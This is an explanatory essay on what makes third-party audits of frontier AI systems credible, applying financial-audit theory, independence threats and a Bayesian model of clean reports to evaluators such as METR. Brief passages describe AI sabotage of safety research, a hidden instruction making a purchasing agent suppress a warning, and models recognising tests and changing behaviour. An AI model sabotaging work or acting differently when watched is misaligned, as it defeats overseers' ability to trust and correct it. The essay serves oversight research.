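# Independence of third-party auditors of AI systems: what makes an audit credible

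## Who audits AI systems, and for whom

In an AI audit, an examiner checks an AI system, or the company that built it, against stated criteria or claims and reports to people who took no part in the work. The audit is third-party when the examiner neither built the system nor buys it. Some of the best-known early audits covered narrow products, such as software that ranks job applicants or predicts which defendants will reoffend. By 2026, outside bodies were also examining the general-purpose models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the "frontier" developers, whose systems are among the most capable. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). How far the public should believe the results depends largely on who the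 auditor is and its ties to the developer.

### The three parties

Accountants have settled terms for the parties to an audit. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, distinguishes a responsible party, which runs an operation or supplies information, from the practitioner who examines it and the users who rely on the result. In an AI audit, the responsible party is the developer (the "auditee") and the practitioner is the auditor. The audit is done for the users, who are outsiders such as a hospital choosing a model, an insurer pricing a policy, a legislator or an ordinary citizen. An auditing handbook's *Glossary of Terms* (2009) defines an assurance engagement, the wider class to which audits belong, as one designed to raise the confidence of intended users "other than the responsible party". A consultant hired by a developer to find faults for its own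 engineers may give very good advice, but that work is not an audit.

Either the developer or the users may hire the auditor, according to ICAEW, and the auditor has to demonstrate independence in both cases. If a company plans to put the report on its website, the auditor cannot know who will read it. ICAEW advises auditors to accept such work only if they can identify a typical user, because otherwise they may be unable to judge whether the criteria suit the reader. This difficulty applies closely to AI, since reports on frontier models have a very broad readership. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, publishes for the public, governments and companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long proposal for how audits of frontier developers should work, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that no single kind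 of audit can serve every use equally well. A buyer may only want to reduce uncertainty, while parties that distrust each other need an audit that is much harder to fake.

Anyone can question a released model, but its answers reveal little about how the developer trained it, which versions run inside the company, or who decided that it was safe to release. The documents that developers publish do not fill this gap. According to Brundage and colleagues, these documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the result generalises and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. There are legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that other parts, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive.

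A case from November 2026 shows how much of an audit's evidence can stay hidden from readers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. In place of that evidence, readers have METR's word and a description of what is missing. Full publication would still have left readers partly dependent on METR's judgment, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

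### First-, second- and third-party audits

Auditors in other industries sort audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone acting for the customer, examines a supplier. Third-party audits are carried out by "external, independent auditing organizations", such as certifiers and government agencies. The wording comes from the international standards body ISO, as reproduced by ERA, the European Union's railway agency. ISO's draft auditing guideline (ISO, 2025) keeps the same division.

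AI researchers have sometimes defined third-party audits more narrowly. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), the first comprehensive survey of the field, classifies paid contractors as second-party auditors and reserves "third-party" for people with no contractual relationship to the company. This difference has caused disputes. The researchers Wilson and Mislove, working as contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. When pymetrics marketed the result as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", other academics objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors.

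ISO's definition of "third-party" suits frontier AI better, because outsiders nearly always need a contract with the developer to see anything non-public. Under the stricter 2022 definition, most of the in-depth examinations of 2025 and 2026 would not count as third-party work. But ISO's looser definition requires only that the auditor be neither the maker nor a customer, so an auditor can be called "third-party" without being independent.

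### Audits and their neighbours

News reports use the word "audit" for several different activities. Brundage and colleagues define an *evaluation* as anything that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation running it. *Verification* determines whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit can include both, but it must end in assurance that stated information is accurate or that the company meets a relevant standard. A model's score on a test of hacking skill is therefore an evaluation result, which becomes part of an audit once someone compares it with what the developer claimed or promised.

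In a *red-team exercise*, invited testers look for ways to make a system fail, much as penetration testers try to break into a company's network. The exercise produces a list of weaknesses, but an empty list may mean only that the testers lacked time or skill. A *certification* is a formal statement, normally issued after an audit, that a product or organisation conforms to a standard. The standard must be definite enough for an auditor to judge whether the product or organisation meets it.

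### What AI auditors examine

Bias audits of hiring tools, such as the pymetrics study, are among the older types of AI audit. The consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) audited HireVue, another screening service, by reviewing documents and interviewing people inside and outside the company. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of placing the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The two auditors used different methods on similar products, but both disputes were over how the client presented the work.

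Platform risk audits cover a whole online service, including its recommendation algorithms and how the company handles the harms they may cause. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires such independent audits of "very large online platforms" such as Facebook. The Act was still a proposal when the 2022 survey appeared.

Evaluators use dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model could do serious damage, for instance by helping with a cyberattack or acting without human control. One example is METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, which METR (2026) lists in a progress report. By the definitions above, these tests are primarily evaluations, and are audits only to the extent that they check a developer's claim.

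In the newest type of audit, an outsider critiques a developer's risk report, which sets out the developer's case that a model is safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's case did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because it had better evidence from its own tests and from the months since the model's release. A pass-or-fail verdict would not have shown that METR accepted the conclusion but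 found the argument for it inadequate.

### Who the auditors are

The 2022 survey covered AI auditing before frontier developers became its main subject. The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to the field, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 replies to a questionnaire. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, said that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". Only 56 of the 152 respondents had ever taken part in an audit, and only 11 had done so as third parties in the strict sense.

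Nonprofit evaluators have since become prominent in frontier work. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, although it uses substantial free model access from them. Anthropic also works with SecureBio. Specialist firms such as ORCAA sell audits. The large accounting and consulting firms were also involved early, since one of the ten people interviewed in 2022 was the AI ethics lead at Deloitte UK, and they may soon bring far more money than anyone else. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

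Governments do some of the testing themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that states can do most of the testing, because agencies struggle to hire and retain experts and to keep up with the industry. They also think a purely private system would risk decaying into "compliance theater". They would have private auditors carry out the examinations and governments set the rules, supervise the auditors and punish negligence.

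Academics and journalists often audit AI systems without permission. The news outlet ProPublica analysed a tool sold by Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Rival companies can also assess each other's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese laboratories do the same, though some observers thought the competition between them was too fierce. Curi also reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too closely tied to the leading companies.

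### How METR's role changed

In 2023 OpenAI gave METR, then a team within the Alignment Research Center, early access to its model GPT-4, and some people came to think of METR as an official auditor. By May 2024 METR had posted a correction, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which said that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. The work consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement, so METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected the findings to inform a decision about release. METR's access was also too limited for an audit, because it could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI eventually released.

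METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using drafts and other non-public evidence. Brundage and colleagues, who include several METR staff, count that review among the first frontier audits and place it at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. The month after that review, METR (2025) announced that it would regularly assess whether the industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the resulting public report. But each company could leave silently before it had approved any disclosure of its non-public information, and METR acknowledged that this pilot exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

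In October 2026, Anthropic began to give a team from the nonprofit METR access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell short of employee-level access. Closer access did not lead METR to agree with Anthropic on everything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

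Older review terms remained in use alongside the new ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing.

### Two grounds for trust, and three things they do not supply

An outsider who cannot check the evidence may still have two grounds for believing the auditor. The first is professional accountability, which means that the auditor has recognised qualifications and duties, and that others can inspect, discipline or sue the auditor for bad work. The second is structural separation, which means that the developer cannot own, choose, pay, direct, silence or remove the auditor. An auditor can have one without the other. A chartered accountant who takes a fee from the company under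 audit is professionally accountable but not financially separate from it. A journalist who tests a product uninvited is separate from the developer but has no professional licence that could be revoked for bad work.

Independence does not guarantee competence. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. Few people have these skills, and many of them work for developers, so a strict rule separating auditors from developers may reduce the supply of able auditors.

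Auditors also need access. In 2024, METR took no money from developers and knew its subject, but still could not carry out a proper evaluation. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often received only the final version of a model shortly before its release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Documents alone may not help much. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

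An audit needs agreed standards, and for frontier AI these barely exist. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science cannot yet support. She observes that companies seldom make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy by building each evaluation around the developer's explicit safety claims and then trying to confirm or refute them. This would give auditors something definite to check, though a developer could still choose claims that are easy to meet. Until there are common criteria, two competent and independent auditors can study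 the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and outsiders will have no way to tell whose work was better.

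## What an outsider can conclude from a clean audit report

A clean audit report is one in which the auditor reports no serious faults. In AI, a fault might be a dangerous capability the developer overlooked, a safeguard that doesn't work, or a false claim about risk. An audit is credible to the extent that a clean report should lower an informed outsider's estimate of the chance of such a fault.

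### Finding a fault and reporting it

DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) defines the quality of an audit as the "market assessed joint probability" that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This is one of the two most cited definitions, according to *Measuring Audit Quality* by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng. The other, from DeFond and Zhang, is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which describes what a good audit achieves. DeAngelo's is more useful here because it separates discovering a breach from reporting it, and an auditor can fail at either.

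Audit quality is the chance that the auditor finds a fault that is present, multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports the fault after finding it. Outsiders act on what they believe these two chances to be, and they may be wrong.

Both d and r are easy to overestimate. Developers test their own systems and fix much of what they find, so the auditor's d should count only the faults the developer missed or hid, which are likely to be harder to find. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) includes this in its model of AI audits. An auditor who repeats the developer's tests with the developer's tools may have a very low d, even if those tests are good. As for r, an honest auditor's finding doesn't help the public if the developer can remove it from the published version.

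### From audit quality to the reader's belief

Suppose that, before the audit, an outsider puts the chance of a fault at p. If a fault is present, the auditor finds and reports it with probability dr, so the report comes out clean with probability 1 − dr. If no fault is present, assume for now that the auditor never raises a false alarm, so the report is always clean. Clean reports therefore come from faulty systems with probability p(1 − dr) and from sound systems with probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a clean report hides a fault:

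P(fault | clean) = p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + 1 − p]

The result is zero if the auditor is perfect (dr = 1) and p if the auditor never reports anything (dr = 0), because the reader has then learned nothing. More simply, a clean report multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − dr, whatever the value of p.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, used the same formula for financial audits, with a single figure for the power of the auditor's tests in place of dr. They distinguished the auditor's credibility, which is that power, from the credibility of the audited accounts, which also depends on how likely an error was before the audit.

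In this worked example, 200 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault, so p = 20%. The values of d and r below are illustrative.

| Auditor | d | r | Faults missed | Faults found but not reported | Faulty systems with a clean report | All clean reports | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and honest | 0.8 | 0.95 | 40 | 8 | 48 | 848 | 5.7% |
| Able but compromised | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40 | 112 | 152 | 952 | 16.0% |
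| Honest, with poor access | 0.3 | 0.95 | 140 | 3 | 143 | 943 | 15.2% |

A clean report from the compromised auditor is nearly as uninformative as one from the honest auditor with poor access, because the first keeps quiet about most of the faults and the second never sees them. The chance of finding a fault (d) is multiplied by the chance of reporting it once found (r), so improving the stronger term does little. If the auditor with poor access became perfectly honest (r = 1), the chance of a fault after a clean report would fall only from 15.2% to 14.9%. Raising d to 0.8 through better access would instead reduce it to 5.7%.

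The starting probability p also matters a great deal, and it can make weak auditors look good. The chair of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, called a 46% deficiency rate in inspections of financial audits "unacceptably high". *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless judges the accuracy of audit opinions to be extraordinarily high. Both can be right, because if only 2% of companies misstated their accounts, an auditor who approved every set of accounts unread would be correct 98% of the time. Likewise, a long run of clean AI audits with no disaster afterwards would reveal little about dr unless outsiders had some independent idea of p.

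Audits can also lower p. Simunic and Stein point out that managers who expect a credible audit can hide less of what they do, so they may behave better from the start. A developer that expects a serious examination has a similar reason to look harder for its own faults. The formula includes this benefit only if the reader chooses a p that allows for it.

### Why the auditor must also look independent

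Now suppose the reader cannot tell whether the auditor is the able, honest one or the able but compromised one, and thinks the two equally likely. The average value of dr is then 0.5, and a clean report leaves an 11.1% chance of a fault. Even if the auditor was honest and its work justifies an estimate of 5.7%, the reader has no good reason to go that low. The reader therefore loses more than a third of the reassurance that the audit could have provided.

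The opposite mistake, taking the compromised auditor for the honest one, is more dangerous because the reader believes the remaining risk is 5.7% when it is 16.0%. In a similar example from Simunic and Stein, an auditor has a reputation for catching 99% of material errors but performs an audit that would catch only 90%. If there was a 50% chance of an error before the audit, the reader believes the remaining risk is 1% when it is 9%.

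The international code of ethics for accountants, issued by the standards board IESBA (2025), requires auditors to have two kinds of independence. The first, "independence of mind", is a state of mind in which nothing that compromises professional judgment affects the auditor's conclusion. Other writers call it independence in fact. The second, independence in appearance, means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. *Exploring The IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), states that "independence of mind is not enough".

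In the formula, independence in fact raises the true r, while independence in appearance affects the r that readers can reasonably assume. An auditor who only appears independent misleads the public. If an auditor is independent but doesn't appear so, the public is left with the 11.1% figure.

IESBA's third-party test has a weakness for this purpose because the accountant applies it. The accountant imagines an impartial person with relevant knowledge who weighs all the facts the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know. A real reader of an AI audit seldom has those facts, since the contract and the finances may be private. Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory, which would let outsiders apply the test themselves.

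A more detailed description of the auditor's methods would be of limited help to an outsider. Simunic and Stein argue that such a description is meaningless on its own, because the reader did not watch the audit and has no reason to believe that the auditor did the work described. Readers rely instead on the auditor's reputation. Lenders and investors who cannot rule out hidden errors will demand better terms or refuse to deal, so a sound company has its own reason to pay for a reputable auditor. A hospital choosing between AI models could apply the same pressure, but only if it can tell which auditors are credible.

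### Five threats to independence

Nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind, so IESBA's code for accountants focuses on circumstances that might bias it, which are sorted into five categories of threat. A threat does not prove that an auditor's judgment was biased, and one circumstance can create several threats.

A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest could influence the auditor. The clearest AI case is an evaluator whose staff own shares in the developer. A subtler threat can exist even when the developer pays no fee. METR, for example, would presumably not like to lose its free access to developers' models. IESBA also counts a fee so low that the auditor may struggle to do the work properly, which would lower d as well as r.

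Self-review is the problem of judging one's own work. IESBA's example is an accountant who installs a financial system and then reports on how well it operates. The same problem would arise if an evaluator designed a developer's safety tests and later judged whether they were adequate, or if an engineer moved from the developer to the audit firm and then examined a model she had helped train. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite evidence that language models favour text they would have written themselves, so an AI auditor built on the developer's own model may also judge that model's output too favourably.

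An advocacy threat exists when the auditor promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers. An evaluator that had lobbied for a developer's preferred AI bill, or defended the developer in court, would find it awkward to then publish a damaging report. Developers can also create the appearance of endorsement without the auditor's help. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate" across demographic groups under a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address how Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces, a practice that had led to legal action in several places.

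Long or close relationships create a familiarity threat, because the auditor may become too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work. Evaluators who spend months inside a developer, as METR's team at Anthropic has begun to do, learn things that a visitor could not. They also get to know, and perhaps like, the people whose decisions they must criticise. This arrangement therefore raises d but can lower r.

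Intimidation covers any pressure, real or perceived, that deters the auditor from acting objectively. An evaluator may fear that it will lose early access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. Raji and colleagues describe a more severe case, in which Google dismissed its own researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. IESBA also includes the pressure an accountant may feel to agree with a client who has more expertise on the matter. AI developers often know far more about their model than outside evaluators do, so an evaluator may drop a correct objection out of deference.

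### What accountability and separation each change

Professional accountability can raise both the chance that an auditor finds a fault (d) and the chance that the auditor reports a fault once found (r). Training and qualifications raise d by making the auditor more skilled, and outside inspection raises it by discouraging auditors from cutting corners. The prospect of sanctions raises r by making it risky to hide a known fault.

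DeAngelo gave a commercial reason why r would vary among auditors. A large audit firm caught covering up for one client may lose its other clients, so it has more at stake than a small firm. Simunic and Stein doubted parts of this argument, which assumes that auditors become cheaper and better at serving a client over time. Researchers had not shown this. The argument also applies poorly to frontier AI because there are only a few frontier developers, so even a leading evaluator has few other clients to lose, and each one is important to it.

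Structural separation mainly raises r, the probability that the auditor reports a problem it has found. If the developer cannot pay, replace or silence the auditor, the auditor has less to gain by suppressing a finding. Outsiders can also check separation more easily than honesty, at least where contracts and funding are public, so they can reasonably assume a higher r. Separation can also raise d, the probability that the audit detects a problem, if it stops the developer from steering the auditor towards tests that the model will pass.

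A developer's power to choose the auditor can make a clean report weaker evidence, even when the auditors are able and honest. Suppose a developer hires three such auditors and may publish any one report. If the system is faulty, each auditor has a 76% chance of finding the fault, and their errors are unrelated, then the chance that at least one report is clean is 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%. A reader who sees a clean report and knows of this practice should put the chance of a fault at 12.3%, compared with 5.7% if the developer had hired a single auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for a clean report.

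Separation can also lower d. An auditor with no history at the developer starts with less knowledge of its systems, and strict separation shrinks the supply of able auditors. Developers may also restrict outsiders' access for fear of leaks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators are more likely to miss dangerous capabilities when they can only send questions to a model and read its answers, with little technical information and little time. The paper reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the Institute is separate from Anthropic.

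Because only the product dr matters, separation helps the reader if it raises r by a larger factor than it lowers d. In the worked example, replacing the able but compromised auditor with the honest one who has poor access raises r from 0.3 to 0.95 and cuts d from 0.8 to 0.3. The remaining risk falls only from 16.0% to 15.2%. If the first auditor had been only mildly compromised, with r = 0.7, the same replacement would have increased the risk.

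Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an AI audit on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit scores zero if a regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor runs the developer's own model on the developer's own logs. They also calculate how often an audit would catch and report a hidden instruction that makes a purchasing agent suppress a warning. An external firm using the same family of models as the audited agent would do this 8.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with unrelated tools and better-protected records. These figures are based on values the researchers chose, not on measurements of real audits, but they still give good reason to think that outside control does little good if the auditor is prone to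 missing the same faults as the developer.

### False alarms, vague criteria and unknown faults

The formula assumes that auditors never report a fault that is not there. Simunic and Stein justify this for financial audits by arguing that an auditor who sees signs of an error will keep testing until they learn whether it is real. AI evaluators often lack the time or access to do that, and Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce false alarms as well as missed faults. Suppose the able, honest auditor wrongly reports a fault in 20% of sound systems. A clean report then leaves a 7.0% chance of a fault instead of 5.7%, a modest change, but a report of a fault would be correct only about half the time instead of always. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people looking for sabotage in records of AI safety research flagged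 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 innocent ones. At those rates, only 1.6% of flags would be right if 1% of cases were sabotaged.

Vague criteria are harder to correct for, because the formula needs a definite standard for what counts as a fault. Without one, an auditor can classify a serious problem as acceptable without missing it or lying about it. A reader with a stricter standard in mind will then read too much into the clean report. Raji and colleagues see this in audits of companies' environmental and social conduct, where the criteria are so broad that certificates risk becoming "cheap talk". AI auditing risks the same problem because it still lacks standard tools and metrics, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Even a precise finding may not stay accurate for long, since Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's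 conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

If an auditor does not test for a fault, d is close to zero, and neither honesty nor separation can help. The US government's standards institute, NIST, regularly tested commercial facial recognition software but did not measure differences between demographic groups until outside researchers had exposed the problem. According to Raji and colleagues, it had overlooked for years that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST could have run a suitable test, but frontier AI may have faults for which no test exists. If half of the 20% starting risk lay in such faults, a clean report from the able, honest auditor would leave a 13.4% chance of a fault.

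A clean result can be weak evidence against rare harms, even when a test for them exists. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result on 520 harmful prompts should shift the odds that a model gives harmful answers at a given rate rather than at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean result multiplies the odds of that rate by about 0.07, which is strong evidence against it. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the multiplier is 0.77, and at 1 in 100,000 it is almost exactly 1. This multiplier plays the same role as 1 − dr in the audit formula. The calculation treats the prompts as roughly independent trials, an assumption that could fail if a model recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

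More prompts would eventually help, but for very rare harms the number needed becomes impractical. Kaur instead proposes a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones more sharply. If skilled testers could elicit harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt would divide the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. Testers who succeeded equally often against both kinds of model would learn nothing from a failure, however high their success rate.

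## Auditors as accountable professionals

An accountable professional stands to lose something by doing bad work. Financial auditors are the most studied example. Legislators and regulators have spent decades adding ways to hold them accountable for their opinions, and researchers have measured whether some of these changes improved audits.

### What makes an auditor answerable

A financial auditor must pass examinations and work under supervision before a professional body or a state licenses her to sign audit opinions. The public can take the licence as evidence that she has some skill, and the authorities can revoke it.

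An auditor owes a duty to people other than the client who pays her, although courts have limited who can enforce it. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on the accounts when buying its shares. Someone who relies on an AI audit published on a developer's website might likewise have no legal claim against the auditor.

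A code of conduct, such as IESBA's with its five threats to independence, turns the duty into rules. An auditor who owns shares in a client breaks such rules even if the accounts she approves are accurate, so a tribunal doesn't have to prove that her opinion was wrong.

An auditor keeps working papers that record the tests, the evidence and the reasons for each judgment, so that another auditor can re-examine them. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, explain that an American auditor who did not document a test must produce persuasive evidence other than her own word that she performed it. At the end of the audit, she signs the opinion in her own name or her firm's.

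Outside inspectors read the working papers of selected audits after they are finished, disciplinary bodies can fine auditors or revoke their licences, and investors who lost money may sue. These elements depend on one another. Inspectors can do little if an audit left no working papers, and revoking a licence does not stop an auditor from working if the work does not require one.

### The argument from deterrence

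The case for trusting such an auditor has three premises: someone can detect bad work, detection leads to a penalty, and the penalty costs the auditor more than she gains by pleasing the client. Let q be the chance of detection, s the chance that a detected failure brings a penalty, L the auditor's loss from that penalty and B the value of the client's favour. The threat deters bad work when

q × s × L > B

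Suppose inspectors detect 10% of bad audits, half of the detected cases lead to a penalty, and the penalty costs the firm $1 million. The expected loss from a bad audit is then $50,000. A firm that cared only about money would do the bad audit to keep any client worth more than that. But a penalty can cost the firm much more than the fine, because a disgraced auditor may also lose its other clients.

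### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships outside its balance sheet to hide debts and inflate profits, and Andersen had approved the accounts. As investigators began examining Enron, Andersen staff shredded documents about the company. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then little of the firm remained.

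By DeAngelo's argument, a firm as large as Andersen should have been especially careful because it had so many other clients to lose. Andersen lost them all, so L was about as large as it could be, but the prospect of that loss did not prevent the failure. The firm may have thought detection unlikely, because American audit firms then reviewed one another's work and no public body inspected them.

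The penalty was also poorly targeted. Prosecutors charged Andersen with destroying evidence rather than with auditing badly, and thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs when the firm collapsed. The collapse left only four large accounting firms, which makes a threat to close another one less believable. A future regulator of frontier AI auditors would have the same difficulty, because few organisations could replace an experienced evaluator such as METR.

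### How often inspectors find bad work

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and punishes bad work. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years.

Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) often find that an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. Among the "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), this was true of 26% of the audits they inspected in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, 2026). Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Inspectors also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they selected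 that year (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

The Big Four's sudden improvement may reflect a change in the inspectors as well as in the auditors. George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, raises this possibility in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year, and he estimates the odds of such a drop by chance at 1 in 6,000. If earlier trends had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year.

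Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of that board's members and cut its budget. Audit firms can contest draft findings in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board removed any. Kramer concedes that his suspicion is speculative. But the secrecy means the public must trust the inspector's conclusions, as it must trust the auditor's, without seeing how they were reached.

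In its report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) lists eight of 64 inspected audits as deficient, but cautions that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially misstated. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, gives broader figures in an analysis published by NACD, an association of company directors. Of 4,668 audits inspected between 2009 and 2022, the PCAOB found 1,451 (31%) deficient, but only 37 led to a major correction of the accounts.

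The 37 cases include only errors that came to light, and an auditor who skips a necessary test has done bad work even if the accounts turn out to be accurate. The 31% is more useful to an outsider who wants to know whether auditors would catch a fault, because the number of corrections depends heavily on how many accounts were wrong to begin with. But the 31% may not hold for audits in general because, as DeFond and Lennox point out, the PCAOB does not choose audits for inspection at random.

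### Whether the penalty outweighs the client's favour

Detection leads to a formal penalty much less often. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and its total fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The fines averaged less than $500,000 per action, which is a small sum for a large firm, although a ban can end an individual's career.

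DeFond and Lennox cite evidence that American auditors lose no significant market share after an unfavourable inspection report is published. In interviews, auditors said that their clients took little interest in the details. Yet an auditor who reports a serious weakness in a client's controls may be more likely to lose the client, so candid auditors may be more likely to lose business than careless ones.

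Individual auditors have a stronger reason to take care, because bad inspection results lower their pay and their chances of promotion. A firm that rewards staff for good inspections can thus penalize careless work even though its customers do not.

### Whether inspection improved audits

Despite these weak penalties, inspection appears to have changed what auditors do. DeFond and Lennox studied audits from 2010 to 2013 of companies' internal controls, the safeguards against errors and fraud in their accounts. They tested whether audit firms issued more adverse opinions after critical inspection reports, controlling for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% for an audit firm with a low deficiency rate (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% for one with a high rate (the 90th).

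After critical inspections, audit firms were more likely to give adverse opinions to companies that were in fact misstating their accounts, which suggests that they had not simply become harsher on all their clients. Audit fees also rose, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work, though the increase was statistically significant only for audit firms that face annual inspection.

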